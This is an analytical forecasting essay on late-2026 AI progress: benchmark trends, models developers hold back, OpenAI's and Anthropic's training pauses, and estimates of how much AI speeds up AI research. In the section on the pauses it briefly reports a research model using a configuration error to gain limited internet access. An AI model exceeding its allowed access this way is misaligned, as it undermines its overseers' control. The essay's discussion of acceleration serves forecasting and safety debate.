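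OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 to mostly negative feedback. Mowshowitz collected the reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. At Every, a company whose 30 staff try new models on their own work before release, nobody who tested Astra switched back to it. The testers found it worse at writing than before and said it stopped too early when building complete programs. Other users complained less and praised its work on hard mathematics and science problems. Mowshowitz thinks the model is highly intelligent but bad at working out what the user wants.

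Most of the scores he lists don't suggest a slowdown. Epoch placed Astra level with Anthropic's Fable on the capabilities index. It scored 41% on Ember-0, a robotics benchmark on which the previous best was 20%. On ARC-AGI-3, it scored 70.3% in the standard harness, up from 62.7% for September's GPT-6 Astra. That gain was much smaller than those of the summer's models, but it came in less than three months.

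The complaints may still matter for AGI. Most office jobs require someone to understand an unclear request and notice when the work no longer matches it. If models kept getting better at hard problems but not at these skills, the index could rise on schedule without AGI arriving. A forecaster who takes the complaints seriously should lower the odds of AGI slightly more than the odds of an automated coder.

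The update should be small, because the problem may be specific to OpenAI's recent training. Several of the users Mowshowitz quotes prefer Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for everyday work, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said upcoming releases would prioritise making the models nicer to work with. The evidence would be stronger if later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same weakness.

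September's GPT-6 Astra had also looked weak to anyone who followed only one general index, where it barely beat GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that Astra cost two and a half times as much per token as Sol but made significant gains on an index of coding agents. On Epoch's index, Astra was 6 points ahead of Sol.

Ramez Naam (2026) made a different sceptical argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, questioning whether AI systems that improve their successors would lead to a sudden takeoff. In November, he wrote in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the length of real research tasks at OpenAI that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's trend implied.

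If Naam is right, forecasts based on those trends need to come down. But progress can fall short of a forecast without having slowed. His figures cover four months inside one company, so they can't yet show whether the growth rate fell. They are better evidence of how benchmark results relate to real work than of a change of pace in the second half of 2026.

Public releases may also miss the newest developments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz conceded that someone looking only at public models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once with Mythos and otherwise continued at its old rate. He thinks Anthropic's internal models rule this out and show acceleration.

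### The best argument for a coming slowdown

The slow progress of models without reasoning supports the sceptics more than any of these releases does. Those models improved by only about 6 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, despite heavy spending. Epoch's trend line for them, extended to September 2026, reaches about 145, 22 points below GPT-6 Astra. At the current pace, 22 points is about a year and a half of progress.

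Much of the advance since 2024 therefore seems to have come from reasoning and reinforcement learning, which arrived just as the older method was producing smaller gains. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much, because reasoning models also benefit from better pretraining. But if the new methods also stop producing gains, companies will need another replacement, and they may not find one in time.

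Reinforcement learning was easier to scale up at first because it used only a small share of total compute. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning a hundredfold would roughly double the company's total compute. Another hundredfold increase would require about 50 times as much compute in total. If gains depend on multiplying the compute for reinforcement learning, they should slow once it uses a large share of the total.

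Longer tasks also take more time and compute to learn from, because a model normally has to finish an attempt before the company can tell whether to reward it. Some work outside programming and mathematics has no reliable automatic test.

Reasoning models, however, have improved along a nearly straight line for two years, during a large expansion of reinforcement learning. The high prices of Mythos and GPT-6 Astra also suggest that companies are building larger models again, so pretraining may still yield gains. Diminishing returns to one method don't have to slow overall progress if companies can combine several.

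The sceptics' case also depends on how long a slowdown would last. If the index grew by 6 points in one year instead of 14 and then returned to the faster pace, it would be 8 points behind, a delay of about seven months. If it grew by 6 points a year from the end of 2026 onwards, it would reach about 188 by the end of 2029 instead of 212, a shortfall of 24 points, which is the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

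In the one example so far, the record dropped below the old trend in September 2023 and the first reasoning models arrived a year later. A similar interruption would push many 2028 forecasts into 2029 but would not rule out AGI within three years. A single case could have been luck, so another replacement may not arrive as quickly.

This argument should carry significant weight in forecasts for 2028 and 2029, but much less in forecasts for the next few months. It would be just as strong if users had loved GPT-6.2 Astra.

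### What would count as a real slowdown

It's reasonable to conclude that progress has slowed if the frontier stays below its earlier trend for two or three quarters, on several measures that still have room to rise. The table shows why a single quarter isn't enough. It compares growth of 14 points a year on Epoch's index with growth of 6, and assumes measurement noise with a standard deviation of 3 points. The last column is the likelihood ratio in favour of the slowdown if the observed gain exactly matches the slower pace.

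| Time | Gain at 14 points a year | Gain at 6 points a year | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 7 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 9 months | 10.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 12 months | 14 | 6 | 35 |

After one quarter, even a result that fits a slowdown perfectly is very weak evidence of one. After three quarters, such a result would raise a 20% probability of a slowdown to about 65%. Other measures could show sooner whether there is a slowdown, but only to the extent that their errors are independent of the index's.

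Saturated benchmarks can't provide that confirmation. In the harness that keeps the model's reasoning between moves, OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose only from 99.9% in September to 100% in November, because there was almost nothing left to gain. METR's older tasks have a similar problem with the strongest models. New tests, or scores in the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, would be more useful.

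Forecasters should also check whether several leading companies have slowed, since Llama 4 shows how far one can fall behind while the others continue. They need to know whether companies are withholding finished models or have paused training. Withholding a model makes progress look slower to the public without slowing it, but a long pause in training could delay AGI as much as a technical obstacle would.

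Epoch's trend line reaches about 170 at the end of December 2026, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. If GPT-6 Astra's 167 were still the record in late January 2027, it would be about to drop below the interval, which rises with the line. At the end of June 2027 the line would be at about 177, but a record that had grown 6 points a year since September 2026 would be at only about 172. A record that low, together with weak results on METR's newer tasks, would be good evidence of a real slowdown and should substantially reduce the odds of AGI by the end of 2029.

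## Models that developers hold back

These tests for a slowdown rely on models that outsiders can measure. In 2026 developers cancelled one major release, delayed others and paused some training, so the public record became a less reliable guide to what the best AI systems can do.

### How far public models lag

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes that Epoch AI dates models by their public release, although Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. The author estimates that dating models this way hides about two months of the American lead over China, where companies tend to rush models out. Two months of progress is just over 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is within the usual variation for a single release.

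A growing release lag would distort the growth rate, just as less frequent releases do, but a constant lag wouldn't. If the lag grew from two months to six over a year, public models would advance by only eight months' worth of progress, or about 9 points instead of 14. Outsiders would see growth slow by a third even though progress inside the companies hadn't slowed. Mowshowitz reports in thezvi that including Anthropic's recent internal models raises the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

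Companies also use far more computing power per task than their customers do. Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, puts the difference at roughly 10,000 times. That is a loose guess, but Mother Jones reports that many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. A customer spending $100 a month would take almost 17 years to spend $20,000. With that much compute, a model can work for longer and make many attempts in parallel, so even a released model may achieve more inside the company than it does for customers. This matters especially for the automated coder, because its test concerns what AI can do inside the company.

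Developers offer some models only to selected customers and withhold others even from some of their own staff. Outsiders learn about these models only if the company lets them. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic showed METR the scores of unreleased models, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Six METR staff are now due to get "employee-like" access to Anthropic, but Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are giving evaluators less access than that phrase implies.

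OpenAI has promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This could reveal a change in the pace of progress before any release, but Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The article adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

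### What a small gain means if the best model may be hidden

In the earlier worked example, a forecaster saw a capability index rise by only 2 points in four months and cut the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 27% to 16%. That assumed the new model was the best its developer had. Suppose instead that there is a probability h that the developer is holding back a better one, and that the small gain is then equally likely under all three growth hypotheses, at 0.6 of the maximum likelihood. The likelihood under each hypothesis becomes:

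new likelihood = (1 − h) × old likelihood + h × 0.6

With h at 40% and noise of 3 points, the likelihoods for the slow, middle and fast hypotheses are 0.83, 0.60 and 0.27. Their probabilities become 41%, 50% and 9%, and the forecast falls to about 20%. Most of the difference from 16% arises because the fast hypothesis ends at 9% instead of 2%.

| Chance that a better model is hidden | Forecast after a gain of 2 points |
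|---|---|
| 0% | 16% |
| 20% | 18% |
| 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 100% | 27% |

Even a forecaster who is certain that the company has something better has no reason to go above 27% on this calculation.

Holding a model back is evidence of fast progress if companies do it more often when progress is fast, perhaps because stronger models worry them more. If the chance of holding back is 30%, 40% and 60% under the slow, middle and fast hypotheses, learning that a company is withholding its best model would raise the forecast from 27% to about 32%, before allowing for any delay. Learning that it is withholding nothing would lower the forecast to about 23%.

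These percentages may overstate the link. A company can withhold a model of ordinary ability because its safeguards are poor, and companies rarely say whether the model's ability or its safeguards led to the decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused releases because its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests, were below the standard that more capable models require.

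### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice. Altman said a security incident in July had forced the company to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) described a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning it uses to prepare models for release, and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run.

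The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It restarted internal use of its frontier models the same day, 11 days after the pause began (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). At the current pace, Epoch's index rises by about 0.4 points in 11 days, which is too little to detect.

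OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The next Astra model released to the public was GPT-6.2, in November. Anyone who tracks progress by counting releases would therefore count one model where OpenAI had developed two.

Anthropic's first pause, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), covered its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and lasted several weeks. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced a broader pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend the delay if safety and security work is behind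 by then. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

Anthropic's pause on public release lasts until the company improves its classifiers. This pause is separate from the six-week delay, which CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes as a delay to a public release. Anthropic had also delayed full internal use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring.

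### Hidden progress and real delay

A company that pauses releases can still use the withheld model for research, perhaps with computing power that customers would otherwise have used, so a pause in releases need not delay AGI. Postponing pretraining does delay the company's next model, and restricting internal use can also slow research by keeping the best model from researchers.

Even a real delay can be shorter than it looks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports Amodei's admission that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. But Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The move could slow later models too.

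When Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it also now waits 14 days before using it to help develop future models, except for safety work. If it trained such a model every three months, the wait would cover about 15% of the time, but it would slow research by less than that because researchers could still use the previous model. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. At the same rate of training, a 90-day wait would keep capabilities research about one model behind permanently.

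The table applies delays of different lengths to the wide AGI forecast from the first section. It assumes each delay affects every company that might reach AGI first.

| Delay to AGI | Chance by the end of 2028 | Chance by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 29% |
| Six weeks | 17% | 28% |
| One year | 8% | 18% |
| Two years | about 0% | 8% |

A six-week pause lowers the odds by about one percentage point, and by less if only one company pauses while its rivals continue. The pauses so far have therefore hidden progress more than they have delayed AGI.

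They also weaken the test in the previous section, which treated a record still at 167 in late January as a warning sign. While Anthropic's releases are on hold, that result would be weaker evidence of a slowdown, but it would still be some evidence because OpenAI and Google are releasing models. The pretraining delay should have little effect on the test. Pretraining comes before reinforcement learning and safety testing, so any gap it causes should appear later in 2027.

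### The call to pace the frontier

Much longer delays are now under discussion. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. He wanted evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits for companies in democracies, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, but he did not want to halt training.

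The evaluators have started work at Anthropic. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps. The United States also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. None of these measures limits how fast a company may train its next model.

In his November essay, Amodei therefore asks Congress for a law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block a company from training or using models past certain capability thresholds unless its safety measures had improved to match. He gives no values for the thresholds. OpenAI proposed its own thresholds on the same day, but through an agreement between companies, and it did not state the limits, who would verify compliance or what the penalty would be.

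Democrats won a new majority in Congress in November, after an election in which many voters turned against AI and data centres, and their House leader had said that regulating AI would be a top priority, as CyberScoop reports. But the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and a law would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A strict federal limit early in 2027 therefore looks unlikely unless the president changes his mind.

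### Whether voluntary pauses can last

Competition is the main reason to expect short pauses. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's plan, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards.

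A joint slowdown would prevent much of that loss, but companies would have to check on one another. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Rivals who agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) advise companies on how to reduce that risk. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination will need government support.

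Public shareholders could add to the pressure to release models. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a company trying to keep its safety values while managing Wall Street's expectations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Anthropic announced the pause. That early rise doesn't show how investors would respond if the company paused for six months and lost its place among the leaders.

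The usual argument against a longer, government-imposed slowdown is based on fear of China, which ChinaTalk considers overstated. Chinese models trail American ones by six or seven months, but ChinaTalk estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American models and methods. When American companies hold models back, their Chinese rivals have less to copy. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead, though probably not eliminate it. These estimates rest on scarce evidence about copying, but if they are roughly right, an American slowdown would be easier to defend politically and would also delay the first AGI anywhere.

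Judging by the record so far, pauses will probably be short. OpenAI's training pauses ended within weeks, and Amodei presents Anthropic's new measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. A more serious incident could change this quickly, since the July incident already led to a pause and changed what the companies' leaders were willing to say.

### Adding a slowdown to a forecast

A forecaster should estimate how long a slowdown would last as well as how likely it is. Suppose there is a 65% chance of no significant delay, a 25% chance of a one-year delay and a 10% chance of a two-year delay. With the figures in the table above, the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 0.65 × 29% + 0.25 × 18% + 0.10 × 8%, or about 24%. The same calculation gives about 14% for the end of 2028. These weights are illustrative, but they show that a possible delay of a year or more lowers the forecast much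 further than a certain delay of six weeks.

This adjustment applies only to forecasts that assume no slowdown, such as the one from Lifland and colleagues. Other forecasts should already allow for political delays.

The calculation also assumes that a slowdown is equally likely whether AGI is near or far, although alarming models could make one more likely when AGI is near. A one-year delay removes only the cases in which AGI would have arrived during 2029 from the 2029 forecast, and these have a total probability of 11%. A 25% chance of delay in those cases would lower the forecast by about 3 percentage points, while a 50% chance, because the systems are already frightening people, would lower it by 5 to 6 points.

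## How far AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies' own models are speeding up their research. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results, which helps researchers build better models sooner, and those better models then help even more. This feedback can change a forecast for the next two to three years more than almost anything else.

Suppose the work remaining before AGI would take four years at the pace researchers kept before AI gave them much help. Starting from December 2026, AGI would arrive in December 2030. If AI has already raised the pace to 1.7 times that and the pace stays there, AGI would arrive in April 2029. If the pace starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year, AGI would arrive in the spring of 2028.

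### The loop and its limits

The loop has three steps. A company uses its best model to do research. The research produces better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability from the same chips. The next model is better at research and more efficient, so the company can run more copies of it. Buying chips and hiring people speed up progress too, but they aren't part of the loop.

Whether the loop can keep accelerating by itself depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and "software capability" means the amount of AI work those chips can do. Doubling software capability then doubles the rate of research. Progress speeds up only if software capability more than doubles each time the total amount of research done doubles. The table assumes the first doubling of software capability takes four months.

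| Software doublings from each doubling of total research | Time for each software doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten software doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 8 years 2 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 3 years 4 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 2 years 1 month |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 1 year 5 months |

The condition is harder to meet if research also needs computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding chips makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling of total research would then have to produce more than two doublings of software capability, unless better software also reduced the computing power that experiments need.

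Work that AI can't speed up sets another limit. If a share f of the work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

If 20% of the work in AI research can't be sped up, such as waiting for long training runs, then doing the rest ten times faster speeds up the whole by only 3.6 times. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't speed it up more than 5 times. If the next model can speed up half of that 20%, the maximum rises from 5 times to 10.

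### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and staffing, along with benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff also interviewed roughly 15 employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

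The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models had previously gained about 15.5 points a year, so the new rate is about 29.

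METR's overall estimate is more uncertain than that interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. Lorica reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The estimate also depends heavily on a few recent models. Three of the unreleased ones, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic gave an estimate of at least 1.5 times in the documentation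 for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report. Adding newer models raised the estimate to 1.9 times, so the change doesn't show that the pace itself rose by that much in six weeks.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants. METR found that AI made few fully autonomous contributions to the research but saw signs that these would soon become more important.

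METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months and found no major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data. It had little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed with each other on some points.

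### AI's share of the acceleration

Forecasters need to separate AI's contribution from everything else that sped Anthropic up, because only AI's contribution feeds back into the loop. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra pace is 0.9. Attributing 80% of that to AI gives:

AI-attributable acceleration = 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

Lifland and colleagues use this figure of about 1.7 times, and METR's report was the biggest reason they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The result depends heavily on METR's central estimates. If AI's share of the acceleration stays at 80%, the ends of METR's range, 1.3 and 3 times, give AI contributions of 1.24 and 2.6 times. The estimate that includes other companies' models gives 1.32 times. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold acceleration, its contribution would be 1.45 times.

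The AI Futures Project had not expected AI to help this much so soon. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues considered whether the model's structure or settings were wrong, but their analysis was preliminary and they reached no strong conclusion.

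A surprising measurement can mean that the forecast was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both. Suppose a forecaster had given a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 times and a 96% chance to 1.3 times. If we treat METR's range as a 90% interval, a reading of 1.7 is only about twice as likely when the true acceleration is 1.7 times as when it is 1.3 times. The probability of 1.7 times should therefore rise from 4% to about 8%. A much larger update is reasonable only if the forecaster already doubted their model or thinks METR's evidence is more precise than its stated range.

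There were good reasons to doubt the model. Its settings were partly guesses because nobody had observed this feedback at a large scale, and METR had seen evidence that nobody outside Anthropic could have used in August. Still, treating 1.7 times as a fact ignores a serious chance that the true value is closer to 1.3.

### What a doubling implies about researchers

Speeding up overall progress by 1.7 times takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

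Her calculation starts from the fact that a model's capability depends on both training compute and software improvements. If progress doubles while compute grows at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Let q be software's share of the growth before AI helped. Then:

software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / q

Doubling overall progress requires software to improve 3 times as fast if q is one half, or 2.5 times as fast if q is two thirds. Cotra's estimate is about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

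She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are about equally important in finding software improvements. If computing power is fixed, the speed-up in software is the square root of the speed-up in labour, so making software progress 2 to 3 times faster requires speeding up labour 4 to 9 times. The table applies the same steps to other values.

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Labour speed-up needed |
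|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.5 to 1.6 | 2.1 to 2.6 |
| 1.7 | 2.1 to 2.4 | 4.2 to 5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 to 3 | 6.3 to 9 |
| 3 | 4 to 5 | 16 to 25 |

Cotra raises her figure to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so researchers need more and more help to keep up the new pace. The figure means that each researcher can do everything, including reading, thinking and talking, 10 times as fast. This is different from giving each researcher nine more colleagues, who would get in one another's way.

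Labour and experiments are only assumed to be equally important. Doubling overall progress would take a labour speed-up of about 4 to 5 times if labour accounted for 70% of the contribution, and 21 to 39 times if it accounted for 30%. A speed-up in the higher range is hard to believe while people still direct most of the work.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Cotra notes that this is close to her figure of 10 times. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a gain for one person isn't the same as a gain for the company.

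Other self-reports are much lower. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. Respondents also reported working three times as fast. METR expected the increase in speed to be larger than the increase in value because people can work faster on things that matter less. When asked the same question about different dates, respondents estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR thought even these answers might be too high.

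We can make a rough correction for exaggeration. When Anthropic reported a 4x gain from Mythos Preview in April, Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, estimated the true gain at about 1.55x, which is the reported gain raised to the power of about 0.32. If the same relationship holds now, a reported 12x gain means a true gain of about 2.2x. In Cotra's model, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, that makes overall progress 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. Taking the 12x literally makes it 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. METR's central estimate can therefore be right only if Greenblatt's correction was too large or Anthropic's newer models help in ways the older ones didn't.

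Records of work done avoid some of the problems with surveys. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that we can still learn a lot about research from this figure. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried, though others at METR disagree.

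The quality of the code is the weak point. If research output depended equally on code and on everything else, as Cotra assumes for labour and experiments, 8 times as much code would multiply output by 2.8. If half the new code were padding or work nobody would have bothered with before, output would double, which is still substantial but well below a 10-fold gain.

### The companies' own measures

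Anthropic also measures how much of its AI research and development each model can do. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with full autonomy. At AL4, the model can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

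Anthropic says about 90% of the work is done in "collaboration" with Claude, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's Claude is building its own next version, company says* (2026). This means that the model does large pieces of the work under close human direction. Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from July, sorted into 542 categories, according to iProfesional's *Claude ya realiza el 26% de las tareas de Anthropic*.

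The index is more detailed than a poll, but Anthropic used its own models in rating the work, and a task that AI leads isn't necessarily important. The index is also hard to reconcile with the reported 12-fold productivity gain. If the remaining 10% of the work used to take 10% of employees' time and has not become any faster, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 10 times, even if everything else takes no time.

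The rise from 1% to 26% in six months is striking, but we can't predict much from it alone. A straight line through the two points reaches 90% around the end of 2027, while an S-shaped curve, which is common when a new technology spreads, gets there in February 2027. Even at 100%, the company would not necessarily have a superhuman AI researcher, because people would still be supervising the work and perhaps choosing all the research directions.

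Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than growth in compute or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

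That is plausible but not certain. The measured 1.9 times is just below the threshold, and its interval extends well to either side. The policy also compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate, which may have been higher than the average that METR used. But expecting progress to double is enough to meet the threshold, so the company could cross it before any index shows a doubling.

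In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

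OpenAI's published measures cover how often its agents complete real research tasks, so they are harder to compare with these. The company says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and nobody outside OpenAI has made a similar estimate of how much OpenAI's models speed up its research.

### How far to trust the doubling

AECI consists mostly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and METR accepts that it may exaggerate real improvement. This matters less for the feedback loop than for AGI as a whole, because much AI research consists of programming and running experiments with measurable results. Models that improve quickly at such tasks should speed up the research. But choosing which experiments are worth running is much harder to test. If models are improving more slowly at that, the loop could slow down once human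 judgement becomes the main constraint.

The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace before October 2025 was 20% below what it could normally have sustained, the true acceleration is about 1.5 times rather than 1.9.

Catching up with rivals probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration too. Opus 4.5 scored about 150 on Epoch's index in November 2025, roughly 4 points below the trend for the best models. Over the following year, Anthropic's extra progress was about 14 points on its own index. If the two scales are roughly comparable, catching up explains less than a third of that, leaving an acceleration of about 1.6 times. METR's estimate was lower, at 1.4 times, when it included other companies' models, which also fits this explanation.

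METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it access to models. Its conclusions therefore deserve more trust than Anthropic's own claims would. But McCandlish admitted, in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster too. That is a reasonable argument for secrecy, but the public still cannot examine the 80% figure, which matters most for the feedback loop. Another evaluator with the same access could help by estimating it independently.

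Future public releases can test METR's estimate. Anthropic's best public models gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5. If the company has improved 1.9 times as fast since then, its best internal model in October 2026 would score about 175, compared with 167 for GPT-6 Astra. If that pace continued, a model released in June 2027 after Anthropic had held it back for three months would score about 186, compared with 177 on Epoch's trend line. Anthropic's pauses could lower that score, so a somewhat lower result would be only weak evidence against the estimate. A score on the trend line would suggest that the acceleration was temporary or that the index had exaggerated it.

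For now, AI seems more likely to be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7 than by any factor outside that range. The range has METR's central estimate at its top because most of the corrections to the published figures would lower them. The main reason for a higher estimate is the evidence that METR saw but the public didn't.

The 1.7-fold speedup from AI applies only to trends from before AI made much difference to research. METR's time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, and that pace already includes whatever help AI gave researchers in 2026. Speeding it up by another 1.7 times would count that help twice. A recent trend should steepen only if AI's help increases further.

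### If the acceleration compounds

Cotra's most dramatic conclusion is a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration continues to compound and leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year. This requires that METR's doubling is real and mostly due to AI, that each new model adds substantially more help than the last, and that no bottleneck absorbs the gains. There is some evidence for both claims about the doubling, but the other two premises are predictions.

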